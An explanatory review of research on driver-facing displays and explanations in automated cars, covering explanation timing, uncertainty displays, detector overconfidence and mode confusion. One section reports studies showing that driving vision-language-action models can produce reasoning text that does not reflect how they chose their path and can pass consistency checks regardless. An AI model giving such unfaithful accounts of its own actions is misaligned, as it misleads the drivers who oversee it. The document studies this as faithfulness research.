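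How early a message has to come depends on how quickly people can use it. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) had 17 people play a computer game where a one-word cue indicated which colour of coin to collect. Players took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on the cue, close to the three seconds an earlier model of attention predicted. A game played with arrow keys is only a rough guide to driving, but three seconds is about three times the notice that Koo's drivers had. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 92 m in three seconds.

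A car can give three seconds' notice of a planned manoeuvre, such as a lane change to make room for a vehicle on the shoulder. It usually can't do so when a pedestrian steps out, because if it had known three seconds earlier, it might not have needed to brake hard. The car therefore often can't explain in advance the manoeuvres that most need explaining.

The car can explain why it braked after the event, when the driver has time to look around and connect the braking with its cause. Bairy and colleagues cite a 2024 study of AI systems by Chen and others that supports giving explanations both before and after an action. Explanations beforehand helped people anticipate bias, those afterwards helped them understand what had happened, and the combination brought their trust closest to the level the system warranted.

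*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a review of 59 articles up to April 2024, makes the usual recommendation of giving reasons in preference to describing actions, and giving them beforehand. But it also notes that there is little research on how different explanations affect drivers. Much of the work concerns passengers. *What and When to Explain?*, an on-road study, aims its explanations at people who take no part in the driving and may feel anxious about that. A message that reassures such a passenger could be wrong for a driver who has to supervise the car.

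### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated videos of an automated car dealing with situations such as a pedestrian in the road or a flat tyre. Each person watched nine situations three times, in random order. The car drove identically and correctly each time, and the only change was in its explanation, which was spoken and written on the dashboard. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, with example messages for a car braking for a pedestrian.

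| Explanation | Example | Comfort relying on the car | Confidence in its driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | 4.59 | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 2.71 | 2.84 |

A wrong reason lowered both ratings, and adding a wrong action lowered them further, but by less. Confidence fell by 1.48 points when the reason was wrong and by another 0.84 when the action was wrong too. In a separate analysis of the messages with a wrong action, viewers were less confident if the announced manoeuvre would have caused a crash.

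Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong messages lowered viewers' confidence in the driving, which had not changed. The viewers' reaction is reasonable unless the messages come from a process separate from the perception that guides the driving. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may be about to make a worse mistake, because pedestrians and cyclists move differently.

These participants watched a short video with nothing else to do, and they could compare each message with the scene. A driver who has stopped watching the road can't make that comparison. The study also measured ratings rather than behaviour, so it does not show whether a supervising driver would respond to a wrong message by paying more attention, switching the system off or ignoring the voice.

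### Explanations written by language models

In Koo's experiment, the messages were true because the experimenters wrote them and used the same event to trigger the voice and the brakes. A language model can write a new sentence for each situation, with much more detail than "obstacle ahead", but this doesn't guarantee that the sentence gives the real reason for the manoeuvre.

Some researchers have a language model observe the drive and comment on it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a video-input model explained driving scenes and then answered follow-up questions about causes and alternatives. These questions can expose contradictions in the model's account. But because the model did not make the driving decisions, even a perfectly consistent account would be only an interpretation of them.

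In other systems, the driving model produces the text itself. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and generates both words and a path for the car to follow. For example, it might generate "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", followed by a series of points for the car to pass through. However, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that some of them derive the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text, so the text may be an after-the-fact explanation of the action rather than the decision that led to it.

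People like detailed explanations. In a survey for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people believed that their trust in an automated vehicle would improve significantly if it could explain its actions. *UniDrive* (2026) presents a system that describes driving risks in words. When 25 licensed drivers compared its explanations with those of other models, they preferred UniDrive's. Drivers in such a comparison can tell whether an explanation fits the scene, but not whether it describes what caused the manoeuvre.

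In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning text functional if generating it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model selected its action. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, and a model generates text about the tree and then a path into the next lane. If the text is faithful, removing the tree should make the car continue straight.

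### Testing whether the text determines the path

The most direct test is to change the text and see whether the path changes. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models on recorded scenes. They reversed the decision in each model's generated text (from "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example), fed the text back and had the model compute a new path from the same images. They also fed in a paraphrase of the original text and subtracted its effect, because any change of wording may alter the path. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the camera images.

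A separate check used the unedited text and measured whether the car's path went to the side the text stated. Three of the models went through both tests on the same set of scenes. The percentages for edited text in this table are the average shift of the path divided by the shift with blanked cameras.

| Model | Shift when the text was deleted | Shift when the decision was reversed | Path went to the stated side |
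|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but the path depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. Reversing the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text had the largest effect of the three, yet its stated direction matched its path less than half the time, which is about chance. A message telling the driver what the car is about to do only has to match the path, but a message explaining why is correct only if the stated reason produced the path, which a good match does not establish.

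Both measures have weaknesses. Blanking the cameras is such a drastic change that even an important sentence might have a small effect by comparison. The direction test is based on the side where the path ends, which can mislead when the manoeuvre is slight. If the car's starting direction defines left and right, a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images by erasing the object named as the reason in the model's text, then ran the model again. The new text consistently left out the object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated text about nudging right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it generated text about nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed much the same.

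Researchers can also ask a model directly about causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions that test whether a model can distinguish the things in a scene that affect the car from those that are merely visible. At a junction, a green light may be why the car proceeds, a pedestrian by the crossing would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car may not matter at all. Most questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would score roughly 46%. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was unrelated to accuracy in predicting paths, so a model's good driving is no evidence that it can identify causes.

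Developers can train for better explanations, within limits. Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes, one of which had additional training to improve its path. The path often improved even where the text had stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a second model to check five links in each explanation:

- from the camera image to the description of the scene
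- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the stated decision
- from the decision to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

An explanation counts as consistent only if all five links hold. Using the checker's scores as a reward in training raised faithfulness by 4% over an existing method that rewards agreement between text and action, and by 18% over training on path accuracy alone. Foutter and colleagues prove, however, that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could compute its path in a way the text doesn't describe and still generate text that passes every check.

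### What an unfaithful explanation teaches the driver

Suppose a car slows because the vehicle ahead has slowed, but the message is "slowing for the pedestrian at the crossing". The driver sees a pedestrian there, finds the message plausible and concludes that the car slows for people waiting to cross. The next day another pedestrian is waiting but there is no vehicle ahead, so the car doesn't slow, although the driver expects it to.

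An unfaithful explanation is harder to catch than the errors in Kaufman's videos, where viewers could see that the supposed cyclist was a pedestrian and their confidence fell. It can be accurate about everything visible and wrong only about the cause, so checking it against the road makes it more convincing. It may therefore damage a driver's mental model more than an obvious mistake, which gives the driver a reason to doubt the system. This is an inference, because the tests of faithfulness examined models and recorded scenes, not drivers. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same drives, one with faithful explanations and the other with unfaithful ones, and asking both to predict what the car will do in new scenes.

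The message about the pedestrian still has some value because it draws the driver's attention to someone who might step out. A designer who cannot verify that the pedestrian caused the manoeuvre could keep that benefit by having the message report only what the system has detected ("pedestrian at the crossing"). Some drivers will probably still infer that the pedestrian is the reason if the message appears just as the car slows.

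## Displays of what the car detects and how sure it is

A message such as "pedestrian at the crossing" reports one thing the car has detected at one moment. A status display can continuously draw the vehicles, people and lane markings that the software has recognised around the car. Another kind of status display indicates only how confident the system is, using a symbol, scale, light or vibration.

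A drawing of the objects the car detects lets the driver check its perception against the road. If a lorry is visible through the windscreen but missing from the screen, the driver has a reason to brake. A confidence display doesn't require this comparison, but the driver has to trust the reading, and a single reading doesn't show what the system is uncertain about. A display can combine the two. For example, Jansen, Colley and colleagues visualised the uncertainty in an automated car's detection of pedestrians, its recognition of vehicles and its predictions of what pedestrians intend to do.

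### A worried face, seven bars and a heartbeat

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple drawing of an uncertain face that appeared on the instrument panel when the automation was in an unclear situation. In a driving simulator, people worked on other tasks while a highly automated car drove. Only some drivers saw the symbol, but all experienced both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also had better situation awareness and knew more about the system's fallibility, yet they trusted the automation more.

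Drivers can reasonably trust a system more after learning that it can fail, because seeing when it is performing poorly gives them better grounds for relying on it the rest of the time. But the face may also have raised trust simply because it seemed human. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, points out that human-like features tend to increase trust regardless of how well the system is performing, whereas an uncertainty display should lower trust when the system is performing poorly.

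Helldin and colleagues, also in 2013, replaced the single symbol with a scale of seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. According to Kunze, drivers with the scale spent longer looking away from the road and working on other tasks than drivers without it, but still took over faster. That is close to ideal at Level 3, but at Level 2 the longer glances away would be a new danger.

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of how such a display changes behaviour. The display showed an animated heartbeat with a number beside it, on the theory that people readily associate a fast pulse with stress. The pulse rose as fog thickened, from 50 beats per minute when visibility was about 1,000 m to 140 at 91 m, in steps of 30 for every 305 m of visibility lost. The screen also flashed red for half a second at each increase.

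Thirty-four people spent 20 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car, searching for targets on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway at 70 mph. About half had the heartbeat display. At the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request because a stopped vehicle was ahead, while another vehicle was passing on the right. For drivers with the display, the minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster (2.1 seconds against 2.4), so the improvement probably came from knowing more about the surrounding traffic when they took over.

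The eye-tracking data support this. When the fog thickened, drivers with the heartbeat display looked less at the tablet, and the share of their gaze on the road rose by about 22 percentage points. They also solved fewer search tasks and reported less trust as visibility fell. The other drivers could see the same fog through the windscreen, but neither their trust nor their work on the tablet changed. They may have been too absorbed in the tablet to notice the fog, or noticed it without concluding that it affected the car's sensors.

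The scenario gave drivers more warning than a real failure might. The takeover request came 7 seconds before the car would have hit the stopped vehicle, or about 219 m away at 70 mph. Visibility had been down to 91 m until then, so the simulated car could warn of an obstacle more than twice as far away as the driver could see. In a silent failure, the car would make no request, and a driver who first saw the vehicle at 91 m would have about 2.9 seconds before hitting it.

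### The cost of watching another display

Just before the takeover request, the heartbeat took up 12% of drivers' gaze. Drivers who had it solved fewer search tasks even in clear conditions, reported more effort, and said they particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking it over months of uneventful driving, and they cite a 2017 study by Large and others in which drivers who watched a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it.

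Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019), whose work Kunze reviews, got more encouraging results in another, longer experiment. Drivers made a simulated 30-minute commute in a Level 3 car on five consecutive days, some with a display that showed each sensor's state in green, amber or red. When the car issued an emergency takeover request on the fourth day, drivers with the display were quicker to look at the road and put a hand on the wheel than those without it.

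Designers can reduce the need to look at a display by putting information where drivers notice it from the corner of the eye. In *Evaluation of variables for the communication of uncertainties using peripheral awareness displays* (Kunze, 2018), participants found brightness, colour, size, speed of movement and rate of pulsing logical ways to express uncertainty, but not position. Pulsing interrupted their other task most, which is a drawback for a continuous signal but could be useful for an urgent one. Kunze later compared a peripheral display with the heartbeat display and found that drivers using the peripheral one spent less effort on monitoring, while the benefits for driving and trust remained. *Feeling Uncertain* is one attempt to convey uncertainty through vibration, which leaves the eyes free.

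In a sorting task by Noah, Gable and colleagues (2017), people matched displays to levels of reliability more easily when the displays described the system than when they described the human. Kunze concludes that an interface should convey the state of the system, such as moderate uncertainty, rather than the behaviour it requires of the driver. However, a sorting task tests only whether people can interpret a display, and it involves no time pressure.

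### A reliability display at Level 2

Most of these experiments concern cars that allow the driver to do something else, but Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a display for partial automation. Forty people aged 39 to 65 drove a simulator in three sessions over three weeks. In the first and last drives they met 20 events, which were bends, traffic jams, worn lane markings and patches of fog. Four of these made the car suspend steering, sometimes while it kept controlling the speed, so drivers also had to work out which part of the task was now theirs.

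One group had a basic display that showed only which functions were on. The other group's display added a cloud, which was medium-sized and yellow when the system was nearing a limit, and large and red when it was about to reach one. A pop-up gave the cause and what to do, such as "Sharp bend, reduce speed to 85 km/h", so the design mixed status information with action cues. These drivers also heard descending notes and felt jerks in the steering wheel when the car handed back control.

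| Measure | Cloud, sounds and vibration | Basic display |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the car cannot steer round every bend (0 to 10, higher is better) | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Knowing that ACC cannot always match the speed of the vehicle ahead (0 to 10, higher is better) | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Average distance from the lane centre after a suspension in fog | about 0.30 m | 0.43 m |
| Perceived workload (0 to 60) | 21.6 | 16.2 |

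The paper's text swaps the fog figures, but its table and conclusions agree with the figures above. The paper also gives two conflicting figures, 10% and more than 40%, for the share of looking time that drivers with the cloud spent on the instrument panel before bends. Either figure is reported as about five times the share for the basic display.

The improvement in understanding is modest. The questionnaire had 12 items about how the automation worked, and the groups differed on only two of them, with p-values of about 0.03. A common correction for testing 12 items would require a p-value below about 0.004. Both groups scored below the midpoint of the scale on the item about braking, so even drivers with the cloud leaned towards believing that ACC could always slow enough, despite having read a tutorial on the system's limits and completed several drives.

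Drivers with the cloud also showed better knowledge and better driving in different situations. They understood more about bends and traffic jams, where the information stayed on the screen for 20 and 8 seconds respectively, but drove no better. In fog, where it was visible for only 3 seconds, they kept closer to the centre of the lane without knowing more or looking at the panel more often. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that the pop-ups taught drivers about limits, while the cloud guided their steering through peripheral vision. But the vibrating wheel or the notes could equally have prompted them to steer, and the experiment can't separate these effects because the same group had all of these features.

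Trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale in the group with the fuller interface and did not change in the other group. *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) likewise found in simulators that giving drivers information about the automation during the drive raised trust and acceptance at both Level 2 and Level 3. A manufacturer may welcome higher trust, but the more useful result for safety is from the heartbeat study, where trust rose and fell with the conditions.

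### What a driver learns from warnings that are usually wrong

In the heartbeat experiment, the researchers controlled both the fog and the display, so the reading was always correct. A car on the road has to estimate its chance of failing, and it will make mistakes. Suppose the system fails in 10 out of 10,000 one-minute stretches of automated driving. The display warns in 8 of those 10 and in 200 others.

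Of the 208 warnings, 8 coincide with a failure, so a warning is right 3.8% of the time (8 ÷ 208). The other 2 failures occur without a warning.

Although only 3.8% of its warnings are correct, the display is good at separating risky minutes from safe ones. It catches 80% of the failures and gives a false warning in only 2% of the uneventful minutes. Most warnings are false because there are 9,990 uneventful minutes, and 2% of them is about 200, compared with 8 correct warnings. A minute with a warning has a 1 in 26 chance of containing a failure, compared with 1 in 4,896 for a minute without one, which makes it almost 190 times as risky.

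A driver who uses the system for an hour a day sees about five warnings every four days, and 25 out of 26 are false. There is a 68% chance that the first ten are all false, so within about a week the driver, who hasn't seen these statistics, will probably have concluded that the warning is meaningless.

The driver also learns from the minutes without a warning. Nothing goes wrong in 9,790 out of 9,792 of them, and an unannounced failure occurs only about once in 83 hours, or roughly every 12 weeks at an hour a day. Long before one happens, the driver has good reason to believe that no warning means no problem. This belief may do more harm than the false warnings, because it is nearly always correct and the driver gets no warning when it is wrong.

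Changing the threshold for a warning makes one of these problems better and the other worse. With invented but plausible figures for the same 10,000 minutes:

| Threshold | Failures with a warning | False warnings | Chance that a warning is right | Unannounced failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 600 | 1.5% | 1 |
| Middle | 8 | 200 | 3.8% | 2 |
| High | 5 | 40 | 11.1% | 5 |

None of these settings produces a warning that is usually right and also catches nearly every failure. A warning that does both would require better information about when the system is likely to fail.

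A weak prediction is more useful as status information than as an action cue, because the harm from false warnings depends on what drivers have to do about them. If a warning means "take the wheel", drivers will do so unnecessarily 25 times for every time it was needed, and many will stop responding. If the warning is a light that grows brighter and prompts drivers to look up from the dashboard, one averted crash easily justifies 25 unnecessary glances.

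The wording of a warning also affects how much drivers trust the display. In this example, "System may fail" is wrong 96% of the time. "Poor visibility" may be true for all 208 minutes, and drivers can confirm it by looking outside, so they lose less trust in the display when no failure follows. The heartbeat worked the same way, since its rate reflected the fog rather than a forecast of failure.

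The experiments gave drivers little chance to become disillusioned with the warnings, because they were short and failures came often. The system in the worked example fails about once in 17 hours, but drivers in the heartbeat study met a failure within 20 minutes, and Monsaingeon and colleagues staged four suspensions in a half-hour drive. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that even one failure in their experiment was more than drivers would realistically meet in that time. Experiments this short can show that a new display helps, but not whether drivers still respond to it after several hundred warnings.

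### Why a detector can be wrong with high confidence

It might seem that engineers could eliminate the two unannounced failures by having the car report whenever its confidence drops. The trouble is that confidence may not drop. A car's object detector is typically a neural network that engineers have trained on images with labels such as "car" and "bus". In a common design, the network picks out regions of the camera image and gives each region a score for every category it has learned, plus one for background, meaning nothing of interest. A formula called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

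confidence in a category = e^(score for that category) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all categories)

Suppose a detector was trained to recognize only cars, buses and trucks, and a traffic cone stands in the lane. The detector might score the region with the cone 1 for car, 0 for bus, 0 for truck and 5 for background. It would then report no object there, with a confidence of e⁵ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁰ + e⁵), or 148.4 ÷ 153.1, which is 97%.

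The percentage compares the available categories with each other and does not measure how well any of them describes the object. If a detector has no category for cones, the percentage therefore can't show that a cone is unfamiliar. Adding a category for cones would fix this example, but other objects without a category would still cause the same problem.

A detector can also give a wrong label a high score when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar view, such as a lorry lying on its side. Training adjusts the network until it gives high scores to the right labels on the training images. It does little to constrain the scores for images that look very different, which may be high or low. Engineers can test whether the percentages are well calibrated, meaning that detections with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. But this test covers only the kinds of scene in the test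 images, so a system that passes it on clear days may fail it in fog.

In fog, the detector may recognise the nearest car with 95% confidence but miss three others beyond it. A display that shows the average confidence of all detected objects will then read 95%, because the average leaves out the missed cars. The reading could even rise as the fog thickens and the detector starts to miss the harder objects.

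One remedy for unreliable confidence scores is to compare several networks, or a camera with a radar, and treat disagreement as a sign of a possible error. This fails when they make the same mistake. Another is to measure visibility separately and lower the displayed confidence when visibility is poor, even if the detector's own scores are high. The car would then show reduced confidence in fog, but this would not help when the detector gets a traffic cone wrong on a sunny afternoon.

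### Drawing what the car has recognised

If the system can't report what it has missed, the driver might spot it from a display of what the system has found. Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021), in *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, tested this with 18 people aged 20 to 25 in a simulated Level 2 car. A head-up display on top of the dashboard showed the view ahead with a box around each object the system recognised. They deliberately used a detector that recognised cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or traffic cones.

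For most of each drive, the hazards stayed out of the participant's lane. They were either a motorcycle in the next lane or a row of cones closing a lane to one side, and the display drew no boxes around them. Drivers with the display could learn what the detector missed without being in danger. Near the end, either cones appeared in the participant's lane after the vehicle ahead moved over, or a car pulled out from a side road too late for ACC to brake. The participant would crash unless they intervened.

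After two drives, people who had seen the boxes had a more accurate idea of what the system could recognise. The clearest difference concerned motorcycles (p = 0.0004), the only one of the 18 questionnaire items that would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The groups also differed on bicycles, although the researchers describe none in the scenarios. If that difference is real, drivers had seen a motorcycle without a box and drawn a sensible conclusion about similar objects, as they should with a working mental model. The groups did not differ significantly on whether the system could cope safely with cones, perhaps because everyone had by then experienced an emergency involving them.

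However, the drivers with boxes did not intervene sooner in either emergency. Some said they were looking at the head-up display when the hazard appeared, and Yang and colleagues think this may have delayed them. The groups also did not differ in how reliable they considered the system or in whether they thought it safe to look away from the road. With only 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the results resemble those for bends in the cloud experiment, where drivers knew more about the limit but drove no better when they reached it.

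It takes more effort to notice that an object is missing from the display than to notice one that is shown. A box around a detected object attracts attention when it appears or turns red. When a box is missing, nothing on the screen changes, so the driver has to compare each object on the road with the display. In a busy street that means a dozen comparisons, repeated every few seconds. A driver who finds that a motorcycle has no box has already seen the motorcycle, and learns from the screen only that the car may not respond to it.

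Drivers can compare the display with the road more easily when the boxes appear over the real objects, as they could on an augmented-reality windscreen. The small picture on a typical instrument panel makes this harder, because the driver has to look down, remember the scene and match it to a simplified drawing. Designers also leave out some objects, such as parked cars behind a barrier, to keep the picture readable. A driver who has learned that the screen omits harmless objects may assume that a missing object is harmless.

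Drivers can also assume too much when an object appears on the screen. A box shows that the system has recognised something, but not that the car will brake for it. In the emergency where a car pulled out of a side road, the system could recognise cars, but ACC could not have braked in time to avoid a crash. Drivers who had seen the boxes were no better than the others at judging whether the system could handle this situation.

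### Tesla's system in fog

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the driver has to supervise throughout, fails to alert drivers when poor visibility limits what it can detect. According to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), NHTSA opened the investigation in 2024 because of crashes in which the feature failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. In spring 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

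The investigation was still at that stage in mid-July 2026. The failure to alert drivers remains an allegation until NHTSA reaches a conclusion. The Associated Press article is mainly about a different crash, in which the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor, and it includes no response from Tesla to the allegation about visibility.

If the allegation is correct, there are at least two possible explanations. The system may not have detected that fog had degraded its view, or it may have detected this but issued no alert because the threshold was too high. Tesla could correct the second fault by changing the threshold. The first would require a better way to measure visibility. Until the car had one, a confidence display would have the same defect as the alert and could show high confidence right up to the crash.

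People without the heartbeat display trusted the car as much in thick fog as in clear air, even though they could see the fog. They were busy with a tablet in a Level 3 car, so the comparison with supervising drivers, who should respond to fog without an alert, is loose. Still, the result suggests that some drivers need to be shown that fog affects the car's sensors as well as their own eyes. A drawing of detected objects might not show them this, because a screen with one car on it looks the same whether the road beyond is empty or the system can't detect anything that far away.

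## Showing which mode is on and who is responsible for what

Displays that show what the car detects, or its confidence level, help drivers judge automation that is running, but they are much less useful to drivers who are wrong about whether it is running. Mode confusion would be rare in a car with one automated function and one switch. In a Level 2 car, however, ACC and the lane-keeping function can each be off, active, or on standby (switched on but inactive until conditions allow it to work). That makes nine combinations, and a Level 3 function adds at least one more.

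Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, describe the car from Novakazi's Gothenburg study, which involved Chalmers University of Technology. It was a modified Volvo with a fairly simple version of this arrangement. The driver's share of the work depended on what was on:

| What is on | Steering | Speed and gap | Watching the road |
|---|---|---|---|
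| Nothing | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Speed control only | Driver | Car | Driver |
| Level 2 | Shared | Car | Driver |
| Level 3 | Car | Car | Car, until it issues a takeover request |

A driver would not easily guess the rules for moving between these states. Pressing the brake or holding down the accelerator ended Level 2 completely, but when the car could no longer detect the lane markings, only the steering support ended. When Level 3 ended, the car went back to manual driving, even if the driver had been using Level 2 beforehand.

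### When steering support stops but speed control carries on

Suppose a driver is following a lorry at 108 km/h (30 m/s) with both functions active and both hands off the wheel. The road enters a gentle bend where resurfacing has covered the lane markings. The lane function goes to standby and its green icon turns grey, without a sound. Nobody is now turning the wheel, so the car runs roughly straight on while the lane curves away:

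sideways drift = (distance travelled)² ÷ (2 × radius of the bend)

On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, the car drifts 0.45 m in the first second. If it is 1.9 m wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it has 0.8 m to spare on each side and reaches the edge of the lane after 40 m, or 1.3 seconds.

ACC is still working, so when the lorry slows, the car slows too. A driver who wondered whether the automation was on would take this as proof that it was. The driver is half right, because only part of the automation has switched off, and this makes the mistake harder to correct than if everything had switched off at once.

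If the lane function stopped because a straight, resurfaced stretch of road had no markings, the car might stay in its lane for several seconds, and the markings might return before it reached the edge. The function would then restart by itself. The driver would never find out that it had stopped, and might conclude that the system copes well with resurfaced roads.

Drivers do not always notice when the mode changes. Novakazi's doctoral thesis, *Design for Perception* (2023), reports interviews with 12 drivers from a study that logged the use of assistance systems in 132 cars over seven months. In many cases, drivers had not noticed that steering support was unavailable while speed control stayed on, and they kept relying on the steering support, sometimes in hazardous situations. Novakazi attributes this to the lack of a sound, since the change on the screen alone had not alerted them.

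A sound may not be enough, however. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson cite a 2020 on-road study by Wilson and others in which drivers failed to notice that they had accidentally switched the automation off, despite a sound and a visual signal. Drivers in that study often worked out the mode from the car's speed, realising that the system was off when the car did not slow down as they expected. If only the steering support stops, the car still slows down, so the driver loses the clue that worked best. An ordinary chime also doesn't indicate what has changed. A spoken "steering off" would identify the task the driver has to take over, but it would take about a second of the 1.3 seconds available on the bend.

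### Forty-five pictures of the same mode

At Delft University of Technology, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding*, tested whether the picture in the middle of the instrument panel tells drivers who is doing what. They collected 23 Level 2 displays from 20 car brands and redrew the main variations without the branding:

- Three drawings of ACC showed the gap to the vehicle ahead as separate blocks, as a continuous carpet, or not at all.
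- Five drawings of lane keeping differed in how many lanes they showed and whether they included a steering wheel.
- For the driver's hands, the display had an icon of hands on a wheel with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel", the icon alone, or nothing.

Combining these gave 45 displays. The final sample was 1,080 people who had driven with both ACC and lane keeping, most of them in the United Kingdom. Each saw one still image and answered questions about it. The first question asked who was controlling speed and distance, and the second asked who was steering. Both had five possible answers, ranging from "The car is fully performing this driving task" to the same statement about the driver. The third asked whether drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel most of the time.

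ACC and lane keeping were both on in every image, but more than 8% of respondents answered that the driver was fully in control of speed and distance, and more than 18% that the driver was fully in control of steering. Around 16% thought the car was doing all the steering. Over 30% thought the car was fully controlling speed and distance. That is a smaller mistake, if it is one, because ACC does control both while the driver supervises. The answers did not differ significantly among the three drawings of ACC or among the five drawings of lane keeping.

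Kim and colleagues interpret the wide spread of answers as a sign that drivers do not understand how they and the car share the work. Some of the spread may come from the questions, because the middle three answers (the car was partly performing the task, the driver was partly performing it, and both were performing it jointly) can all be true at once. About a third of the sample chose one of the extreme answers for steering, which is better evidence of misunderstanding.

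The experiment also compared only different ways of showing "on", with no image in which one function had stopped. It therefore doesn't show whether any of these drawings would help a driver notice the change on the resurfaced bend. A still image may be a poor test of a display that drivers normally see changing as they drive.

The display improved respondents' understanding only of what to do with their hands. When it showed nothing about hands, 82.5% correctly answered that they had to keep them on the wheel. This rose to 87.8% with the icon and about 94% with the icon and text, so adding both cut the share of wrong or unsure answers by two-thirds. All respondents had been given the correct answer in the introduction to a survey that took about four minutes, but more than one in six of those without a reminder on the display had missed it, forgotten it or come to doubt it.

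"Keep hands on steering wheel" is worded as an action cue, but when the message stays on the screen, it works more like a statement of who is responsible. Many cars show it only as a pop-up after the driver has let go, so drivers can learn that it is fine to let go until the message appears. Some of the drivers Novakazi interviewed found the constant reminders annoying because the car steered well enough for them to assume it was hands-free.

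As a side effect, more of the people who saw the text answered that the driver was doing all the steering. This is wrong about the lane function, but it is a safer mistake than believing the car needs no help.

### Sixteen drivers with two levels of automation

The Gothenburg drivers used a real car in traffic, although the Level 3 function was a Wizard-of-Oz simulation. Each drive lasted about 45 minutes and included roughly 8 minutes of Level 3 in each direction. Halfway through, the researchers switched between displays A and B, varying which came first. During Level 2, display A filled the centre of the panel with a picture of a hand on the steering wheel, while display B used a small icon.

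| Error | Drivers who made it | Times with display A | Times with display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching Level 2 off by accident | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Trying to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Taking hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Keeping hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Being unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The number of drivers who tried to start Level 3 is 15 in the paper's table but four in its text. Four is more likely, because only five people accounted for all the wrong or unnecessary actions reported in a companion paper on the same drives.

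Taking hands off the wheel at Level 2 is the most dangerous of these errors. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered by the wheel as if to test what the car would do. In the other nine, drivers let go completely after switching the function on. They may have thought they were in Level 3, or they may have known the mode but let go out of habit from the minutes when that was allowed. A camera pointed at the wheel can't distinguish these two explanations. Keeping hands on the wheel at Level 3 is equally ambiguous, because a driver who understands the mode may still not trust it.

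Kim and colleagues suggest that drivers let go of the wheel less often with display A because its picture of a hand is larger. They do not credit display B with the much bigger drop in attempts to start Level 3, from 16 to 3, because they found nothing in its design or in the interviews to explain it. Both conclusions may be right, but the counts are weak evidence for either. A few drivers repeated the same mistake many times, so one driver could account for most of a difference between the displays.

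An earlier study in the San Francisco Bay Area, described by Novakazi, found the same uncertainty about responsibility with another pair of functions. Twenty people drove a car with a Level 2 function and a simulated Level 4 function, which drove in congested traffic without supervision. Some thought they could disengage from driving at Level 2 because the car seemed to be sharing control with them. At Level 4, they were free to do something else, but many still felt responsible for monitoring the car because they had switched the function on and were sitting in the driver's seat.

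### Errors a display could fix and beliefs it has to overcome

In *Mind Over Matter* (2025), Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson went back to the Gothenburg recordings to look for the causes of the errors. They compared what drivers did with what they said aloud at the time and in interviews afterwards. They counted 64 errors, sorted into three types, and traced each to one main source:

- Drivers misunderstood what the system was for in 28 cases, including 24 of the 25 cases of mode confusion.
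- They carried over habits from another car in 13 cases. All of them owned a car with ACC, which they could switch on when they liked.
- They expected abilities they had read or heard about in 12 cases. One driver thought Level 3 would work well in the city because of something he or she had read.
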